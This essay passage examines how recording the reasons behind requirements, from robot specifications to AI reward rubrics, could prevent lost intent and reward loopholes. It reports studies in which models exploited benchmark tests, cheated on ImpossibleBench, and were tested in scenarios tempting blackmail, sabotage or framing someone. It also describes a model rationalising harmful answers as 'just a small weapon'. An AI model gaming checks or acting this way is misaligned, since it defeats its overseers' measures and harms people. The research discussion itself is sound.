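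Navarro, Lundqvist and Leveson, in *An Intent Specifications Model for a Robotic Software Control System*, apply the method to Tessellator, a robot that a Carnegie Mellon University team built to service the Space Shuttle. About 17,000 tiles protected the Shuttle's underside from heat, and after every mission workers had to inject each one with a toxic waterproofing chemical. The table traces one requirement for the program that moved the robot's base around the hangar. It uses a version of the design that Navarro and colleagues modified for study.

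| Level | Entry | Recorded reason or link |
|---|---|---|
| 1, goal | Move the base to the places where the robot can service the tiles | None needed at the top |
| 1, requirement | When a computer is steering, prompt the laser scanner automatically | The program can use its position to correct its course and to know when it has arrived |
| 1, assumption | The base must stop before the scanner takes a reading | The scanner's calculations assume a stationary base and cannot correct for motion |
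| 2, design principle | Determine the position before and after each segment of the route | Links up to the requirement and the assumption |

Suppose an engineer later wants the robot to finish sooner and notices how often it stops. A description of what the program does and how would show the stops, but not that a reading taken while moving would be wrong. The engineer can learn this by following the links from the design principle to the scanner's limitation. If the hangar bought a scanner that could correct for motion, the engineer could also tell from the links that the stops were no longer necessary, which would not be clear from a bare rule to stop before each reading.

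Now suppose a learning algorithm controls the base and earns a reward for finishing quickly and taking all its readings. It would earn more by not stopping. The designer can see from the recorded assumption that the reward should check that the base was still during each reading, but the algorithm's incentive won't change unless the designer adds that check.

The same document includes examples of the unstated constraints that obstacle analysis looks for. One hazard it lists is the base becoming unstable, which can happen when the robot's arm is extended while its stabilizing legs are up. To prevent this, the arm may move only when the legs are down, and the legs must stay down until the robot has stowed the arm. Neither constraint can be derived from the goal of moving the base to the right place.

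Even this demonstration has gaps. The scanner's accuracy is given only as "TBD" (to be determined), so a reader can't tell how far to trust a position. Two of the three links down from the scanner requirement also seem to have an extra digit typed by mistake, so they point to no principle in the published extracts. One such error is trivial, but a large project has thousands of links to maintain.

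### When an assumption fails

TCAS, a system that warns airline pilots of possible collisions, shows how much rework a late discovery can cause. About four years after engineers completed its original requirements and design, just before testing on commercial flights, experts noticed that the design did not adequately cover cases where the other aircraft's pilot does not follow the advice of their own TCAS. TCAS therefore had to be able to reverse advice it had already given. According to Navarro and colleagues, this required extensive changes, some of which introduced subtle errors that took years to find and correct.

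A written assumption that the other pilot will comply might not have made anyone doubt it sooner. But it would have shown which parts of the design depended on it. Navarro and colleagues lay such dependencies out in a matrix, with requirements and assumptions in the rows and design principles in the columns. If each row affects one column and each column serves one row, a change stays local. If many rows affect many columns, one change can force a redesign. The same layout works for a reward. Here it is for a key-value store, assuming that the project had a separate test for correctness and benchmark for speed:

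| | Correctness test | Speed benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Programs get back what they stored | Depends on it | |
| The store becomes faster | | Depends on it |
| Generated values can stand in for real data | Depends on it | Depends on it |

When the assumption in the last row fails, both measures need repair. A team that noticed the fault only in the correctness test might switch that test to unpredictable values and consider the problem solved. A program could then store the unpredictable values and keep recomputing the predictable ones in the benchmark. The team could have seen from the matrix that both measures needed checking.

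Leveson and colleagues also recommend starting a new safety analysis whenever a change in conditions makes a recorded assumption false. For a reward, training a stronger model is such a change. For example, the assumption that agents couldn't look up a benchmark's answers may have been sound until agents became good at searching a project's history. The assumption can become false without any change to the benchmark, so a team would need to review its assumptions with each new model as well as each new version of the reward.

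### What tracing does for people

Navarro and colleagues expect intent specifications to make changes cheaper and safer, but they demonstrate the method without measuring its effect. Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed measured the effect of simpler trace links, which connect a requirement to the code that implements it. In a controlled experiment, they gave developers maintenance tasks on programs they had not written, some with trace links and some without. Developers worked faster and produced more correct solutions when they had the links. Patrick Rempel and Mäder compared open-source projects and found fewer defects in those with more complete tracing, although careful teams may both trace more and write better code.

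Leveson and colleagues cite studies that compared safe companies with otherwise similar unsafe ones. Top managers' concern about safety distinguished the two groups best, and an effective safety information system came second. This is again a correlation, and a safety information system covers much more than recorded reasons.

The links that matter most for lost intent run the other way, from a requirement back to the conversation or decision behind it. There is much less evidence about these links. Mucha and colleagues reviewed 77 articles and found 16 techniques evaluated in a single case study each, 13 built only as prototypes, and six evaluated more broadly. They also counted the passages that mentioned each benefit. Learning for future projects had the most, with 21, while better software quality had 13 and finding missing requirements had two. These counts reflect what authors wrote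 about, so they don't show that tracing is bad at finding missing requirements.

Someone takes each recorded need and looks for the requirement that answers it. A need without a requirement is probably an omission. They then trace each requirement back to its source. If no source is recorded, the requirement may rest on knowledge that nobody wrote down, or it may have become obsolete.

For a rubric, checking forward from needs would be the more valuable of the two, because anything missing from the rubric gets no weight. Physicians wanted answers that didn't bury an emergency referral in verbose text. If that wish had been on a list of needs, a reviewer could have seen that no criterion in the training rubric covered it. The check takes little effort once the list exists, but it can't find a need that nobody stated.

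These benefits depend on the reader wanting the system to work. A developer who learns what a piece of code is for will normally try to preserve that purpose, so more information leads to better changes. An optimizer that is not rewarded for preserving the purpose has no such reason to use the information. The experiments therefore support giving reasons to people who revise an objective, but they measured speed, correctness and defects, not how well a specification withstands a search for loopholes.

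### Why people stop keeping the records

Requirements engineers have known about these benefits for decades, yet many projects record little. The problems that Mucha and colleagues found most often in the literature concerned people rather than tools. Many participants think that tracing takes more work than it is worth, partly because one person does the work and another benefits. An analyst may never need the link between a requirement and an interview, but a maintainer who needs it five years later can no longer create it. Analysts who don't know what the links are for tend to create only the required ones.

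Links also go out of date. Once users find a few wrong ones, they lose trust in all of them and avoid using them, which leaves even less reason to maintain the rest. Automatic tools help less than one might hope, because people have to check the suggested links.

Tracing requirements and recording reasons may be worth the effort because late corrections are expensive. Mucha and colleagues cite studies in which fixing a requirements problem during coding cost five to ten times as much as fixing it earlier. But they found very little research on what happens to projects that fail to trace requirements to their origins, and they list tracing's return on investment as an open question.

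Tracing only what seems valuable can save effort. Mucha and colleagues report that one such method took 35 percent less effort than tracing everything. But somebody has to decide in advance what will matter. The developers of a key-value store would hardly have spent time recording that the store must keep data, and an agent exploited that omission.

Reward functions may be a better place to try selective tracing than software in general. A reward for a self-driving car might have five or ten terms, and an afternoon would be enough to record the most useful thing about each, the assumption that lets it stand in for the goal. Rubrics are harder because a training set can contain thousands of questions with dozens of criteria each, and language models write many of those criteria. A model could easily supply a reason for every criterion, but that reason would be a plausible explanation rather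 than a record of what some stakeholder wanted.

### Criteria that must cite the request

In 2022, Thomas Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports, which document what an AI system optimizes and what its designers assumed. The designers update the report as the system and its surroundings change. Like most engineering records, it serves the people who revise the objective. Designers could also give recorded reasons to the verifier that applies a criterion, or to the model during training.

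Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, built traceability into the reward itself. They trained a model to write interactive web applications and had another language model write the rubric for each task in five steps:

1. Expand the user's request, settling choices that could lead to quite different applications.
2. List the requirements, each with the words of the expanded request that support it.
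3. Group the requirements into modules that a user would recognize.
4. Split the modules into items that can fail independently.
5. Merge duplicates, and drop or rewrite any item without valid support in the request.

The model in training receives the same expanded request. A citation rule is sensible because it prevents a decision that appears only in the rubric writer's notes from supporting a criterion. This reduces the risk that the model will lose reward over information it was not given. OpenAI found such faults in SWE-Bench Pro, where some tests required details that the task description never mentioned.

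The rule can also exclude context. The instructions for listing requirements prohibit adding "typical app behavior" or "domain assumptions" unless the request states them. One task is a poker quiz that shows five random playing cards and asks the player to name the hand. Its rubric has 17 items, covering the countdown timers, three difficulty levels and score display, but none requires the five cards to be different.

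Anyone who plays cards would insist that the five cards in a hand all be different, but nobody would think to put that in a request. A program that drew each card from a full deck of 52 would repeat a card in about 18 percent of hands. A judge who knows poker might deduct points for this under "five random playing cards", although the rubric doesn't require the cards to be different.

When engineers trace a requirement backwards and find no source, they investigate, because the requirement may rest on something too obvious to write down. The filter that Jin and colleagues use drops or rewrites such items. It might be better to set unsupported criteria aside and show them to a person. If the person confirms that the cards must differ, that requirement can be added to the request, which both the model and the judge receive. The expansion step could add it too, but its instructions focus on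 choices that might vary between programs, and most programmers would deal five different cards without being told.

Jin and colleagues did not test the effect of the citation rule separately, but they did test another kind of tracing, from a failed criterion to the code responsible. In their worked example, an application reports the player's accuracy but leaves wrong answers out of the total, so it shows 100 percent after the first correct answer, however many were wrong. The judge quotes the faulty lines. If the program as a whole scored below the average for its group, training gives those lines three times the usual weight.

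Adding these links raised the pass rate on MiniAppBench, a separate benchmark of web applications, from 33.00 to 41.25 percent. The benchmark has its own scoring procedure, so the improvement is not only a higher training reward. But the links help a model learn only what the rubric already contains. They would not help with repeated cards, since no failed criterion would lead to the code that dealt them.

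### Giving the reason to the verifier

A verifier might apply a criterion better if it were given the reason for it. Suppose a medical rubric requires an answer to name a drug and its dose, and a note explains that parents might otherwise give too much. With this note, the verifier has a reason to refuse credit to an answer that names only the drug. Credit for partly met criteria like this was the most common kind of false credit Mahmoud and colleagues found. But their weak verifier also gave credit for statements it inferred from the context, and a stated purpose might lead it to infer more.

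The closest experiments changed the wording of rubrics but did not isolate the effect of giving reasons. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models' grades for school essays with human grades. One version of the instructions combined additional context, three example essays and a separate question for each criterion. On one set of essays, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with human graders from 0.497 to 0.544 on organization and from 0.474 to 0.552 on ideas. Agreement was measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two graders rank all the essays identically and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Llama 3.1 did not benefit consistently, and its agreement on organization fell from 0.547 to 0.529. The design does not separate the effect of the context on GPT-4o's improvement from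 that of the examples.

In *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), five language models from three companies acted as judges, applying the same rubrics. An editing model then rewrote the clauses on which they disagreed most, with access to their explanations but not to any human ratings. The table shows the change from the original rubric on each dataset.

| Dataset | Agreement among the judges | Agreement with people |
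|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| Dialogue | +0.027 | +0.005 |

Only the first figure met the standard Han and Kim had set in advance. The clearer wording therefore made judges of news summaries more consistent but did not bring them detectably closer to the experts. As a control, the editing model also rewrote an equal number of other clauses. Agreement with people was slightly higher with the control edits on all three datasets, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

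This is what one would expect if the editing model lacked the relevant context. It could settle on one reading of an ambiguous clause, but it couldn't ask the people who wrote the guidelines which reading they meant. Agreement among judges could easily mislead a team that used it to check whether a rubric had regained its context. The people who wrote a criterion could supply the reason for it. Neither study compared verifiers with and without such reasons, though the experiment would be easy to run.

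Mahmoud and colleagues showed that a verifier can apply a rubric correctly and still favour the worse answer when the rubric omits something important. Even if recording reasons worked perfectly, a reason attached to one criterion couldn't make up for a missing criterion unless the verifier were also allowed to judge the answer as a whole.

### Teaching the reason to the model

AI companies now explain the reasons for many of the principles they want their models to follow. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have, gives reasons for much of its guidance. OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, on the grounds that more capable models need judgment in cases that their instructions don't cover. Engineers record rationale in the same hope that a reader who understands the purpose of the rules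 will cope better with such cases.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, provides some support for it. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before further training, the model misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant had behaved well lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the training examples also discussed its values and explained its choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

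The team generated the better examples with added instructions about ethics, then removed those instructions before training, so the answers may also have improved in other ways. In a related experiment, the training examples showed Claude advising people who faced ethical dilemmas. These examples worked as well as the ones modelled on the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. Leaving out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, raised misalignment from about 1 percent to 19 percent.

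These experiments compare good actions with and without an explanation, which is not quite the same as comparing rules with and without reasons. The training also never rewarded the bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in environments that encourage it.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested that harder case. They wrote three constitutions and trained a copy of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, on each. Every version told the model to be honest, to avoid harm, to favour America, to prefer certain cheeses and never to game an evaluation. The cheese and America rules were there because the original model had neither preference, which made it easy to see whether the training had worked. The constitutions differed in the reason they gave:

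| Constitution | Reason for the rule against harm |
|---|---|
| Bare rules | None |
| Assigned rules | The constitution assigns the rule to the model |
| Value-grounded rules | America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI |

After this training, the researchers rewarded the models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 training steps. The models with constitutions had reached 60 percent by then, and by step 120 they were about as harmful as the original. All three constitutions gave similar results.

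The models had retained their rules. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for instance because an improvised blade was "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model after the same training was 34 percent. Such arguments were about as common in models that had learned a value behind the rule as in those that had learned the rule alone.

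In the other experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained the models on coding tasks with exploitable tests, then gave them problems from ImpossibleBench, where passing the tests means violating the task description. On short programming problems, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 percent. The models with assigned and value-grounded rules learned to cheat too, and any difference between them was within the variation between training runs. Adding questions about the constitution to the training, with a reward for following it, did not reduce the cheating. The constitutions still had some effect on tasks unlike those in training. On short written tasks with exploitable grading, models that had learned a constitution cheated about half as often as the original model.

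Khursheed and colleagues left the bare-rules model out of the coding experiment, so for reward hacking they compared one kind of reason with another but didn't compare either with giving no reason. They also ran the initial training only once for each constitution. Every coding task in the later training was exploitable, which is more extreme than ordinary training.

The reasons were also unusual. A motive for obeying "never game an evaluation", such as America's interests, doesn't help identify which shortcuts would defeat the purpose of a particular test. The reason in the robot's specification did help, because it explained that a reading taken in motion would be wrong. The explanations Kutasov and colleagues used may have worked better because they were tied to the situation at hand, or because the training included no reward pushing the other way.

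A fairer test of recorded rationale would train groups of copies of one model on a reward with a known gap, varying only the task description across the first three groups. The first would get the requirement alone, the second the requirement with its specific reason, and the third the requirement with unrelated text of the same length. In the fourth group, the model's description would stay unchanged, but a person would get the reason and could use it to revise the reward before training. Judges who knew the intent would count the exploits in each group.
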